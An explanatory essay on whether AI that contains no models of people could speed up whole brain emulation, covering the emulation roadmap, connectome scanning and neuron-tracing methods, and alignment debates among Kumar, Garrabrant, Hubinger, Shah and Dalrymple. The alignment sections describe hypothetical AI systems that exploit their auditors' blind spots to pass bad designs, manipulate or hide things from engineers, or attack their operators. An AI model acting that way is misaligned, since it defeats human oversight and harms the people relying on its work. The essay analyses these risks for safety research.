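# Using AI to speed up whole brain emulation, and the conflict with keeping human data out of AI

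## What are brain emulation and AI without human models?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a mind into a computer. Software would reproduce how one particular brain works, closely enough to think and behave as the brain's owner would. The running program is called an emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and even the digital worms and flies that neuroscientists have built so far behave only roughly like the real animals.

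Human-model-free AI comes from a different field, AI safety. A human model is anything inside an AI system that represents human preferences, thinking or behaviour well enough to predict or imitate them. A human-model-free AI is designed to contain no such models, or as few as possible. Some researchers have suggested using this kind of AI to help build emulations of human scientists, who would then work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

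### Copying a brain

Neurons are brain cells that signal to one another mostly with brief electrical pulses. A neuron passes its signal to the next cell at a synapse, a junction with a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres between the two cells. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience, and learning and memory depend on those changes. A connectome is the complete wiring diagram of a brain, showing which neurons connect to which and through which synapses. Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005) proposed the word in *The Human Connectome*. Vogelstein (2011) recalls in *Q&A: What is the Open Connectome Project?* that it first referred to coarse maps from MRI scanners. Other neuroscientists soon began using it for maps of the connections between single neurons, which are the kind emulation needs.

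The modern field dates from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap published after a two-day workshop in Oxford where specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing discussed the obstacles. The roadmap divides the work into three stages. The first is scanning, which with present methods requires a dead brain and destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image them under an electron microscope. In the second stage, software must turn the images into a functional model by tracing each neuron through the stack, finding the synapses, and adding rules for how each part responds to input and changes over time. The third stage is simulation, which runs the model on a large enough computer, with a simulated body and surroundings so that the emulated brain has something to see and act on.

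*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) also counts recording living neurons as essential, because wiring alone doesn't show how often and how strongly each neuron fires. For example, biologists published the wiring of the nematode worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but no digital worm yet crawls properly, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

All this rests on a hypothesis that may sound odd at first: that one can copy a brain without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom separate knowing why a piece of cortex has the organisation it has from knowing what its parts are and how each responds to signals. Only the second kind of knowledge goes into the model. If the parts and the local rules are right, then whatever the brain does with them should follow, whether or not anybody can explain it. (They grant that some broader understanding will be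 necessary in practice, if only to tell which data matter and to test the result.)

The hypothesis requires a level of detail, between the single atom and the whole brain, below which finer events don't matter to behaviour, so that a simple formula for a synapse's effect, for example, can stand in for its chemistry. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible, as the roadmap acknowledges. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the level lies between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, but the question is still open. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student working on brain wiring at MIT, sees no scientific consensus on what would be good enough.

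### Emulation, simulation and whose brain it is

People often use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably, but the roadmap gives them different meanings, and the difference can be put in symbols. Let *x(t)* be the state of a brain at time *t*, *I* its input and *O(t)* its output. The brain changes by some rule *f* and produces behaviour by some rule *g*:

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and *O(t) = g(x(t))*.

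A program with its own rules *F* and *G* simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the program produces the brain's behaviour through the same internal process.

No program could strictly pass even the easier test. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so a tiny initial difference would make a brain and its copy diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own random noise. Such a copy would do something the original might well have done, though not exactly what the original goes on to do.

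Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because the diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

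The roadmap's scale of success also distinguishes between a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do, and a higher level, the individual emulation, which keeps most of the memories and skills of the brain that was scanned. This distinction matters just as much for any plan that needs a particular scientist's skills.

The very large brain simulations in the news haven't reached either rung. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* describes a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany that has shown it can run a network with as many neurons as the human cerebral cortex, about 20 billion, and 100 trillion connections. The network is as large as a human cortex, but its wiring isn't copied from any person's synapses. Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, told reporters that even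 with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

A model by the mathematician Jianfeng Feng of Fudan University comes a little closer to emulating an individual. It simulates all 86 billion neurons in the brain, and an MRI scan of Feng's head guided their density and connections. On 14,012 graphics processors, it took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. But each point in such a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, according to Schons, so the scan almost certainly lost the details that make Feng a mathematician. The model's signals matched Feng's real brain signals only moderately.

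### From worm to human

Neuron counts give a first idea of how far off a copy of an individual human is. The table's mapping results come from the full report by Zanichelli and colleagues, and its other figures come from the report's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | Complete, in several individuals |
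| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | Complete, in one female and one male |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | About 1 mm³ of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | About 1 mm³ of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked |

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them in the female fly. The male fly's map is the largest complete one so far, with 166,700 neurons, because it includes the nerve cord as well as the brain. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) reports that this map took 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take more than 20 million years of labour.

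Comparing neuron counts understates the difficulty, because a microscope has to image the brain's whole volume, and human neurons are far bigger than a fly's. The human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's but about 30 million times the volume. The one cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have imaged in this detail is about 0.00007% of the whole brain.

The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to four male brains and finds that these, together with five female brains from a later study, support only an average somewhere between 61 and 99 billion. An error of about a third hardly matters for judging feasibility, because the gap between the fly brain and the human brain is so much larger.

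### Why keep people out of an AI

The other idea starts from alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems do what people want, or what is good for them. Alignment researchers worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. Nobody can fully write down what people want, so much alignment research tries to have AI learn it from what people say, do and approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave reasons to be wary of that approach.

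They use "human models" broadly, to cover models of human values learnt from evidence such as stated preferences or observed behaviour, and also models that imitate other aspects of human thinking without regard to values. Their argument depends on the difference between our actual preferences and the procedures for evaluating them. Our actual preferences are what we would want on reflection, and the goal is to satisfy those. The evaluation procedures are stand-ins, such as checking whether we approve of something after looking at it for a limited time with limited information. A human model captures the stand-in. An AI that can predict very accurately whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome knows what they will approve, which is not quite the same as what is good for them. If the AI optimises hard enough for approval, its results will no longer match what people would want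 on reflection. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In their example, engineers have built an AGI and want it to design a mass transit system for a new city. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that the AGI is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. They give it data from an invented city, then from stranger invented cities to see how it handles the unfamiliar. It produces sensible-looking designs, supported by arguments and figures. Should the engineers now give it the real city's data and build what it proposes?

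Kumar and Garrabrant think that depends heavily on what the AGI knows. The engineers can only check whether a design looks good to them. If the AGI has learnt about tunnels, gradients and timetables but nothing about its checkers, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If the AGI also has a model of what its checkers approve of, it could pass by producing a bad design that happens to fit their blind spots. And if bad designs that look good are easier to find than good ones, a system aiming at approval will tend to produce the bad ones.

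In an invented example, 20 of 100 possible designs are good, and good designs pass inspection 90% of the time. If the AGI knows nothing about the inspectors, bad designs pass only by luck, say 10% of the time. Then 18 good designs and 8 bad ones pass, so a design that passes has about a 69% chance of being good. If the AGI instead tailors its bad designs to the inspectors so that they also pass 90% of the time, 18 good designs and 72 bad ones pass. A design that passes then has a 20% chance of being good, the same as before inspection, so the inspection is worthless even though the inspectors are just as careful.

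Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audits. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and its auditors' judgement. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing tells you about another. They compare the problem to an exam in which a student who has studied the subject gets a mark that reflects knowledge of it, while one who has studied past papers gets a mark that reflects skill at passing exams.

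Even without human models, engineers may end up selecting for designs that fool them if they repeatedly reject flawed designs, adjust the system and try again. This pressure is weaker because it acts only once per round of testing, whereas a system with a human model can adapt to its auditors throughout its search.

The argument assumes that the AGI knows about its auditors and is under some pressure to please them. An AGI that understood people perfectly but gained nothing from their approval would leave the audit more or less intact. But engineers may not be able to count on having built that AGI rather than a slightly different one, because of bugs. Even with a sound theory of safe AGI, they might implement it wrongly, so Kumar and Garrabrant want every system close to the intended design to be safe too. A faulty system's behavior will depend in some way on what it knows, and they see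 three ways in which knowledge of people makes a fault worse.

One risk of human models is that the system's values may be encoded wrongly. An AGI meant for a limited task might, by mistake, maximise an objective without limit. That is bad if the objective is solving puzzles, but if it is tied to human preferences and somebody has reversed a plus or minus sign, the system works towards what people least want. Another risk is manipulation. A good psychological model of the engineers makes it much easier for a system to guess which loopholes they will overlook, or to hide things from them, and Kumar and Garrabrant think that a system which models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them. The third risk is that if an AGI correctly represents what people value and acts to protect it, an outsider can put pressure on the AGI by threatening those things.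 In all three cases, the claim is that human models make the worst outcomes more likely, because those outcomes depend on information about people, though they may not make catastrophic bugs more frequent.

The remaining two reasons rest on a more speculative premise, that a system which models human preferences is more likely to end up simulating something human-like. That simulation might be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating minds inside a computation "mind crime". The simulation might also have aims of its own. Predicting what a goal-directed reasoner will do can turn into a search through many candidate programs, some of them goal-directed reasoners themselves, so the system could come to contain an agent that nobody meant to build. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling adds only a little to this risk. The loss of independent audits is the strongest of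 all their reasons, because it requires only a fallible checker and a system that has learnt what the checker likes.

### What the approach gives up

Today's language models are about as far as an AI can get from being free of human models. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and Schons points out that, with enough of one person's text, they imitate that person's word choices, preferences and opinions. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to pick up human models than one trained on human text and video. Evan Hubinger's STEM AI, which would learn only science, engineering and mathematics, is a similar proposal. But in 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant found almost no practical engineering work on safe AGI without human models, and they admitted that one plausible reason was that such work is hard.

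An AI can acquire human models without anyone intending it. A transit system exists to carry people, so it is hard to specify a good one without describing them. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. Keeping an AI completely free of human models may therefore be impossible, and the practical question is how much information about people reaches it. Explicit instructions also usually leave out something people care about, and a machine has to model people to work out what they meant and fill the gaps. For some jobs, imitating human thinking may be the best way to perform well, and the AI may then pick up human preferences in a form that is hard to remove.

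The first difficulty they list is usefulness, and it is the one that most needs an answer. Suppose that an AGI without human models has mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing. Giving a few people, or everyone, a superintelligent tool that encodes none of their values does not obviously lead to a world in which those values are realised. Kumar and Garrabrant leave the problem unsolved. Somebody would have to find worthwhile tasks that engineers can specify without reference to people, and would have to do so unaided or with machines that also do not model people.

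## Why use an AI that does not model people to build emulated people?

Whole brain emulation is a candidate for the kind of task Kumar and Garrabrant were looking for. It could be very valuable, and engineers might be able to describe it as a problem about tissue and microscopes, without mentioning anyone's preferences. Evan Hubinger suggested it in a single sentence in 2020, as a possible remedy for a weakness in his STEM AI proposal.

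### STEM AI and what it cannot do

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks the same four questions of every proposal. Would we be happy with an AI that pursued the training objective? Will training reliably produce an AI that pursues it? Could a leading developer train an AI this way without losing its lead? And could the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for?

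Developers would train a STEM AI only on abstract technical problems. They would also use transparency tools, which read what goes on inside a neural network, to make sure the model isn't processing information about anything else. The result might be a very strong problem solver that is much less able to trick people.

Hubinger doesn't think the restricted training is enough to make the system safe. He expects the best possible solver of science problems to adopt intermediate aims that are useful for almost any goal and would put it at odds with people. The inspections have to prevent this. Even a model that reasons only about its set problems could build a second model that reasons about the outside world. He suggests that developers could either forbid all goal-directed search inside the model or allow only "myopic" search, which tries to meet a fixed standard for the answer and ignores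 the answer's effects. He hopes either rule would be easier to enforce if the system doesn't model humans, because a system that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

"An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI" argues that STEM AI could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, through work such as protein folding or nanotechnology. The gains might even create a lead big enough to fund a lot of work on aligning other systems. But STEM AI does badly if the main job of the first advanced AI is to help align the second. It is the only one of the eleven proposals that can't do alignment work at all, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them, and STEM AI's safety comes from not doing so.

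Hubinger worries that new technology from a STEM AI could leave the world worse off by making advanced AI much easier to build without making anyone better at aligning it. Developers could reduce this danger by focusing the STEM AI on applications that might help with alignment. His only example is whole brain emulation, and he says it is quite unclear whether this is possible or would actually help.

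He doesn't say why emulation would help, but presumably it's because an emulated person already knows a great deal about what people want. The AI could build the scanners and computers without ever having to think about human values, because the emulated person would do that.

### Jupiter, a scanner and a tree of people

Scott Garrabrant suggested a version of this idea in February 2021, in a discussion about human models with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript. Shah said that STEM AI would frighten him more and more as it grew far smarter than people. Garrabrant replied that nobody should rely on it forever, and gave a concrete example that he called silly: "turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent some scanning tech, run a literal HCH."

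HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's name for an imagined tree of people. The person at the top receives a question and can ask copies of themselves smaller questions. Each copy can consult further copies, and the answers pass back up the tree.

The idea comes from a way of training AI. Let *H* be a person and *M* a model, and write *Amp(M)* for the answers that *H* gives when *H* can consult *M*. Developers train *M* to imitate *Amp(M)*. A better *M* makes *Amp(M)* better too, so they train again on the improved answers, and so on. If they ever reached the point where

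*M = Amp(M)*,

the model would answer just as the whole tree of people would. Getting there exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, as Hubinger notes. The general method is called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), and any real use of it produces only a learnt approximation to the tree.

With an emulation of a suitable person and a computer the size of a planet, you could run the HCH tree itself instead of approximating it. In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant calls this literal HCH a lot safer than IDA and says that only computing power and technology separate the two. A STEM AI might be able to supply both.

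The tree has to end somewhere, because otherwise everyone could forward the question to a copy and repeat whatever came back, and then any answer would fit the rules. In the version Garrabrant describes, each question comes with a budget, and anyone who passes on a smaller question passes on a smaller budget (half, in his example). Once the budget runs out, nobody can consult anyone else.

Participants in the discussion disagreed about how far to trust such a tree. Donald Hobson thought that a small tree would probably preserve human values, roughly, but that in a big one, ideas might take over because they spread well from copy to copy. Joe Collman worried that well-meaning people with vast computing power, if asked whether they like bananas, might decide to tell you how to save lives instead. Shah suggested choosing people who try to do what the user wants. Hobson added that somebody deep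 in the tree who is given a small chemistry problem helps most by solving it, because other copies are already working on everything higher in the tree.

Hobson also wondered why anyone who had emulations would bother with the tree. They could put copies of several safety researchers in a virtual village and let them work for a hundred virtual years while five minutes passed outside. That would mean running them about ten million times faster than real time, so he assumed incredibly powerful computers. Garrabrant thought this was much the same idea as HCH. The emulations would have to do more in the village, though, because a villager has to learn and remember for decades, while a person in the tree only has to answer one question.

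### Asking for a scanner without mentioning brains

Both versions need a brain scanner, and somebody has to give the AI the task of inventing one. Garrabrant had in mind problems like the game of Go, where a computer can check who has won. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learnt Go by playing against itself. Hobson pointed out that unlimited computing power could solve any such problem by brute force, so the AI only has to find a faster way to an answer that the rules already determine, and nobody has to explain human preferences to it. But Garrabrant admitted that he didn't know how to get from problems like these to reliable brain scanning.

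Hobson then tried to state the scanning problem without mentioning brains. The AI would receive some lump of biochemicals and have to "find a way to get as much information as possible out of it". He immediately had to add that he meant a certain kind of information, because a complete record would include the random jiggling of every molecule. This qualification brings back some of what he meant to leave out, because an engineer who tells the AI to record, for example, the synapses and the proteins in them has told it something about how brains work.

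Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubted that this sort of AI has any decisive use. In Bensinger's transcript, he argued that an AI that can't deal with people looks uncompetitive and unable to take over the world or solve alignment. He found brain scanning a helpful but not fully convincing example, and asked for another.

Garrabrant couldn't give him a good example based on known physics. He described an imaginary universe in which cracking a particular code gives you unlimited computing power. An AI that knew only computer science could crack the code, and people could then run HCH. He took this to show that nothing about intelligence itself rules the plan out, and that whether it works depends on which technologies our universe allows. That is a fair answer to the objection that the plan is impossible in principle, but it gives no reason to think our universe allows such a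 technology. Brain emulation is still the only detailed real-world example.

Ben Pace, who was relaying the audience's questions, suggested that many kinds of advanced technology could be decisive, as nuclear weapons might have been for someone who invented them in 1800. Collman objected that whoever gained the advantage would still have an unsolved alignment problem. This objection applies less to emulation than to a weapon, because emulated people could work on the problem.

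A participant called Gurkenglas raised the possibility that the AI could at least work on the abstract part of alignment, the theory of how agents in general make decisions. Gurkenglas also warned that a system that understands agents might attack whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents less frightening than reasoning about humans, but still frightening. Shah said that anyone building an AI that does not model people should probably forbid it from reasoning about agents too. If they are right, the AI can contribute only technology, and not even the abstract theory.

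### Why Garrabrant would study it and Shah would not

Garrabrant thought there was a moderate chance that AI is much easier to align when it doesn't model people, and a small but not negligible chance that such AI could save the world. He still thought the approach deserved a lot of attention, because none of the other options satisfied him.

He also thought the two approaches could fail in different ways. If an AI has to discover how to reason about science, it may reason in an alien way that its developers can't follow. If it learns to reason from people, it will contain human models, and he had no hope of inspecting it and distinguishing legitimate thinking about people from attempts to manipulate them. Distinguishing thoughts about physics from thoughts about people seemed more achievable to him, perhaps after twenty years of work. Since either danger might be smaller than it looks, he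 wanted researchers to keep both approaches open. Far fewer were working on AI without human models.

Shah was only a little more pessimistic than Garrabrant about the plan itself. They differed mainly because Shah saw a good alternative in human oversight, in which people examine an AI's reasoning, test it on difficult cases and correct it. He expected oversight to work well enough to prevent manipulation, and he preferred a approach likely to succeed that might halve the risk to an unlikely one that might reduce it further. He judged IDA more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as the whole plan. In his own summary, beneath Bensinger's transcript, he still favours pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

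Developers can't easily combine the two approaches because, as Shah conceded during the conversation, an AI learns more about people when they judge its reasoning as well as its conclusions. So the disagreement is largely about how well humans will be able to read and correct an AI's thinking. Brain emulation is unnecessary if they can do this well, but otherwise it may deserve a few researchers even though it is unlikely to work.

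### Dalrymple's uploading plan

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known online as davidad, proposed a plan for making the same emulated researchers that does not require an AI that knows nothing about people. He presented it in Oxford in May 2023, at a meeting described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). The organisers reasoned that an emulation would share human values simply because it is a copy of a human brain. They wrote that this would reduce the risk from AI only if AGI does not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort can speed emulation up a lot, and the effort does not create new dangers.

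That November, Dalrymple discussed the plan online with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an organiser who posts as jacobjacob. Their conversation, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), compares the plan with OpenAI's Superalignment project, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. In Dalrymple's plan, the researcher would be a copy of a human, so it might be easier to trust than a language model. Dalrymple called the plan the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The cost quoted in the discussion was about $500 billion over 15 years.

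The plan starts with expansion microscopy. Technicians slice a preserved brain and swell the slices in a gel to eleven times their original length in each direction, so ordinary light microscopes can resolve details as fine as synapses. Fluorescent tags mark the proteins in the cell membranes. Dalrymple wanted these proteins marked because he thought they control how a neuron responds. He argued that thought is too fast for chemicals to diffuse much further than across a synapse, so everything else must be electrical, and voltages exist only across membranes.

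The scan still shows only dead tissue. *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposes that researchers also experiment on slices of human brain and on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. They could record an organoid's neurons firing, then slice and scan it. With enough pairs of recordings and scans, a machine-learning system could learn to predict living activity from a scan of dead tissue, and so fill in the numbers the emulation needs.

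Microscopes account for most of the cost. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cm³, and expanding it elevenfold in each direction gives about 1.9 m³. One microscope scans about 10⁻¹⁴ m³ of this per second, so the whole scan takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, excluding research and running costs.

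X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, would be far cheaper. Dalrymple estimated $3 billion for 300 X-ray beamlines, assuming that engineers can make the method ten times faster. X-rays can distinguish very few kinds of tag, so this works only if the size and shape of a synapse reveal which proteins it contains. Finding out whether they do would still require using the slow method on samples from every area of the brain. He estimated a chance of about 70% that membrane proteins would be a serious obstacle, and about 30% that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be.

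In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple also ranks the jobs by how soon AI could speed them up. The first is tracing neurons in images, which deep learning had been helping with since 2017. The next three, in order, are predicting activity from the scans, controlling the microscopes more cleverly, and engineering the equipment. The last is planning the manufacture of the microscopes and keeping them in repair. He thought automating this would take something close to a superintelligence, able to maintain a fleet of robots alone. Narrow tools could do much of the earlier work, and he set no rule about what the AI may know about people.

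By then he was no longer pursuing the idea. In the comments below the conversation, he wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be frozen, unable to learn or form memories. He thought these might still be enough if people can split hard thinking into small, separate pieces, an assumption called factored cognition that HCH also depends on. But even if that worked, and even if the uploads could learn, he didn't think the plan would save the world.

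Dalrymple went on to run the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency for almost three years before handing it over (ARIA, 2026). By then his view of AI had changed a great deal. In *Dialogue*, writing as davidad in January 2026, he argued that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading language models had grasped what it means to be good. *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, reports his estimate of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* gives that figure as the bottom of his range, and notes that nobody has yet faced the hardest problem, because today's models aren't really superhuman.

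Dalrymple now places much of his hope in language models, which are almost the opposite of AI that does not model people. If he is right about them, there is much less reason to take the long route through emulation, but Garrabrant's worry still applies if superhuman systems behave differently.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Hubinger nor Garrabrant makes the full argument, but together their remarks form one with five premises, each of which raises its own questions.

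1. **Developers can build an AI that is good enough at science to advance brain emulation but contains few or no human models.** Can the AI do this work without learning about people?
2. **This AI is safer than one that models people, and stays safer while it works on brains.** Does scanning a human brain already create a human model? What risks arise before a complete emulation exists?
3. **The AI can deliver working emulations.** How does AI turn brain tissue into a wiring diagram, and how is a wiring diagram made to run as a brain?
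4. **Emulated people can solve alignment.** Could emulated researchers do this, and would they need to learn in order to do it?
5. **There is time.** Could emulation arrive before somebody builds dangerous AI of the ordinary kind?

All five have to hold for the plan to work. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the plan would have about a 17% chance of working. Those odds could justify some research, which is all Garrabrant asked for, but they would be too low to justify relying on the plan.

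Dalrymple's version needs only the last three premises, plus some assurance that the AI tools are safe to use. How much the first two premises matter therefore depends on how powerful an AI the third requires. Keeping the AI from learning about people gains little if emulation requires only software that traces neurons and fits models to recordings. It matters much more if emulation requires an AI that can invent new scanners and run the factories that make them.

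## How does AI turn brain tissue into a wiring diagram?

Tracing neurons through images was first on Dalrymple's list of jobs that AI could speed up, and software already does most of it. People still prepare the tissue, run the microscopes and correct the software's mistakes. For a whole mouse brain, the usual estimate is that correcting mistakes would cost several times as much as everything else.

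### Fixing, cutting and imaging

The first step is fixation, in which chemicals lock the molecules of a dead brain in place before they decay. With mice, technicians can pump the chemicals in through the heart, so that the blood vessels carry them to every part of the brain. Fixation alters the tissue slightly. For example, the gaps between cells lose their exact shape.

An electron microscope resolves details a few nanometres across, but only at a surface or in a very thin section. *Advances in multiscale myelin imaging* (2026) describes two ways to image a larger volume. In one, a machine cuts the tissue into sections 50 nanometres thick or less and collects thousands of them on a tape. Technicians can stain and image these sections again, but software has to align the images precisely before anyone can follow a neuron from one section to the next. In the other, a microscope images the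 face of a block of tissue, a diamond knife or ion beam removes a thin layer, and the microscope images the new face. These images are already aligned, but the process destroys each layer, so nobody can retake a bad image.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. In that estimate, as reported in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, cost $200–300 million, and produce about 500 petabytes of data. A human brain would produce 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, two to three thousand times as much, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

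*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) puts the cost of storing the mouse brain images in the cloud at more than $1 billion. At the same price per byte, storing a human brain's images would cost over $2 trillion. Even for a mouse, computers would therefore have to process the images as they come off the microscopes and keep only a compressed version. Nobody could then go back to the raw images to settle a doubtful junction.

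### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy, which Dalrymple's plan relied on, can now resolve enough detail to map dense wiring. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) describe their version, LICONN, in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. They add a gel ingredient to the fixative, which gives the proteins points where a gel can attach. They then slice the brain and form a gel inside the slices that bonds to those points. Heat and chemicals loosen the tissue so that it can stretch, and the gel swells about fourfold. A second gel stops it shrinking back, and a third swells it again. The tissue ends up about sixteen times its original size in each direction, and a fluorescent dye that sticks to proteins of all kinds makes the cells visible.

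The microscope resolves about 280 nanometres sideways and 730 in depth. Dividing those figures by sixteen gives an effective resolution of roughly 20 and 50 nanometres, which is coarser than that of the best electron microscopes but fine enough for people to follow thin axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. To check this, Tavakoli's team used mice in which a few neurons also produced a green protein. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon without seeing the green signal and made an error on one, a rate of 1.1 errors per millimetre. They did somewhat worse on dendritic spines, the tiny stalks on a neuron's input branches where most excitatory synapses sit, identifying 259 of 289.

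LICONN is still slow. A standard microscope took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, in 132 overlapping blocks that a program fitted together. At that pace, one microscope would need nearly 400 years to image a 500 mm³ mouse brain, about four times the 100 or so microscope-years that the Wellcome plan needs. But light microscopes are much cheaper, and Payne expects faster ones to match electron microscopy's resolution and throughput at a tenth of the cost.

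Light microscopy's bigger advantage is that it can show particular molecules. An electron microscope can show that two neurons share a synapse, but not which receptors the synapse contains. Tavakoli and colleagues used antibodies, which each attach to one kind of protein, to locate receptors and calcium channels on the neurons they had traced. The method doesn't work for every protein, because expansion damages some of the sites where antibodies attach. Imaging each additional label also takes more microscope time, so the team trained a neural network to predict the positions of two synaptic proteins from the general protein stain alone.

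E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, uses colour to make tracing easier. In its PRISM method, genetic engineering makes each neuron in a mouse produce a random subset of 18 protein tags. The 262,144 (2¹⁸) possible combinations are too few to give each of the mouse's 70 million neurons its own, but neighbouring neurons will rarely match. If the software loses an axon and finds a similar one further on, the tags help show whether the two belong to the same cell.

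Payne, a developer of PRISM, predicted in 2024 that it could map a whole mouse brain within five years, at a hundredth of the expected cost. His forecast assumes that the volume imaged grows about tenfold every year. Using PRISM for human emulation is also a problem because neurons have to make the tags while they are alive, so a person would presumably need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying.

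### How a network traces a neuron

With either kind of microscope, the result is a three-dimensional image made of tiny blocks called voxels. Segmentation means working out which voxels belong to the same neuron. Older programs first marked the boundaries between cells, then grouped together all the voxels that no boundary separated. A small gap in a boundary could make the program treat two cells as one.

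Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) introduced flood-filling networks, which combine the two steps and trace one neuron at a time. The program picks a starting voxel, called a seed, inside a cell. The network receives a small window of the image around the seed and a map of the voxels already assigned to this neuron. At first the map contains only the seed. The network estimates the probability that each voxel in the window belongs to the same neuron, then updates the map.

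If the probability is high near one side of the window, the neuron probably continues in that direction, so the program moves the window there and runs the network again. The updated map is part of the next input, so each step can extend or correct the last. When the window has nowhere left to move, the program saves the filled region as one segment and starts again from a new seed. Google reported that these networks were about ten times as accurate as earlier deep-learning methods.

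The networks make two kinds of mistake. A split error leaves one neuron in separate pieces, and a merge error joins pieces of different neurons. Either can happen where an axon becomes very thin or the image has a flaw. Merge errors are harder to repair because a proofreader has to notice that the shape is wrong and find the place to cut, whereas a split leaves a loose end from which to look for the missing piece. *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* therefore used settings that produced few merges but more splits.

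Another way to avoid merges is to segment the same tissue twice and keep two voxels together only if both attempts put them in the same segment. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* combined two flood-filling segmentations this way. Either way, the first pass produces many fragments, which a second program must join.

Tavakoli and colleagues compared their segmentation of the LICONN data with 99 axons and dendrites that people had traced by hand. The first pass contained 413 splits and no merges. The second program, which joins pieces automatically, reduced the splits to 31 without merging any axons or dendrites, although it attached some spines wrongly.

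### Checking the shape as well as the image

A flood-filling network processes the image through a small window, so it can build an object that is clearly not shaped like a neuron. PATHFINDER, a newer system from Google and the Janelia research campus, adds a check on the overall shape. It finds possible ways to join fragments, then judges whether each result looks like part of a real neuron (Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, 2025).

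*MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier called SHAPE, which judges whether a candidate object has a plausible shape. SHAPE receives 8,192 points from the object's surface, all within 10 micrometres of a point on its centre line. Its examples of plausible shapes come from 1,795 mouse axons that people had already checked. The implausible examples are fragments from two different neurons that the researchers joined on purpose. PATHFINDER searches for the set of joins that gives the best overall reconstruction. Researchers can make SHAPE stricter to get fewer merges or more lenient to get fewer splits.

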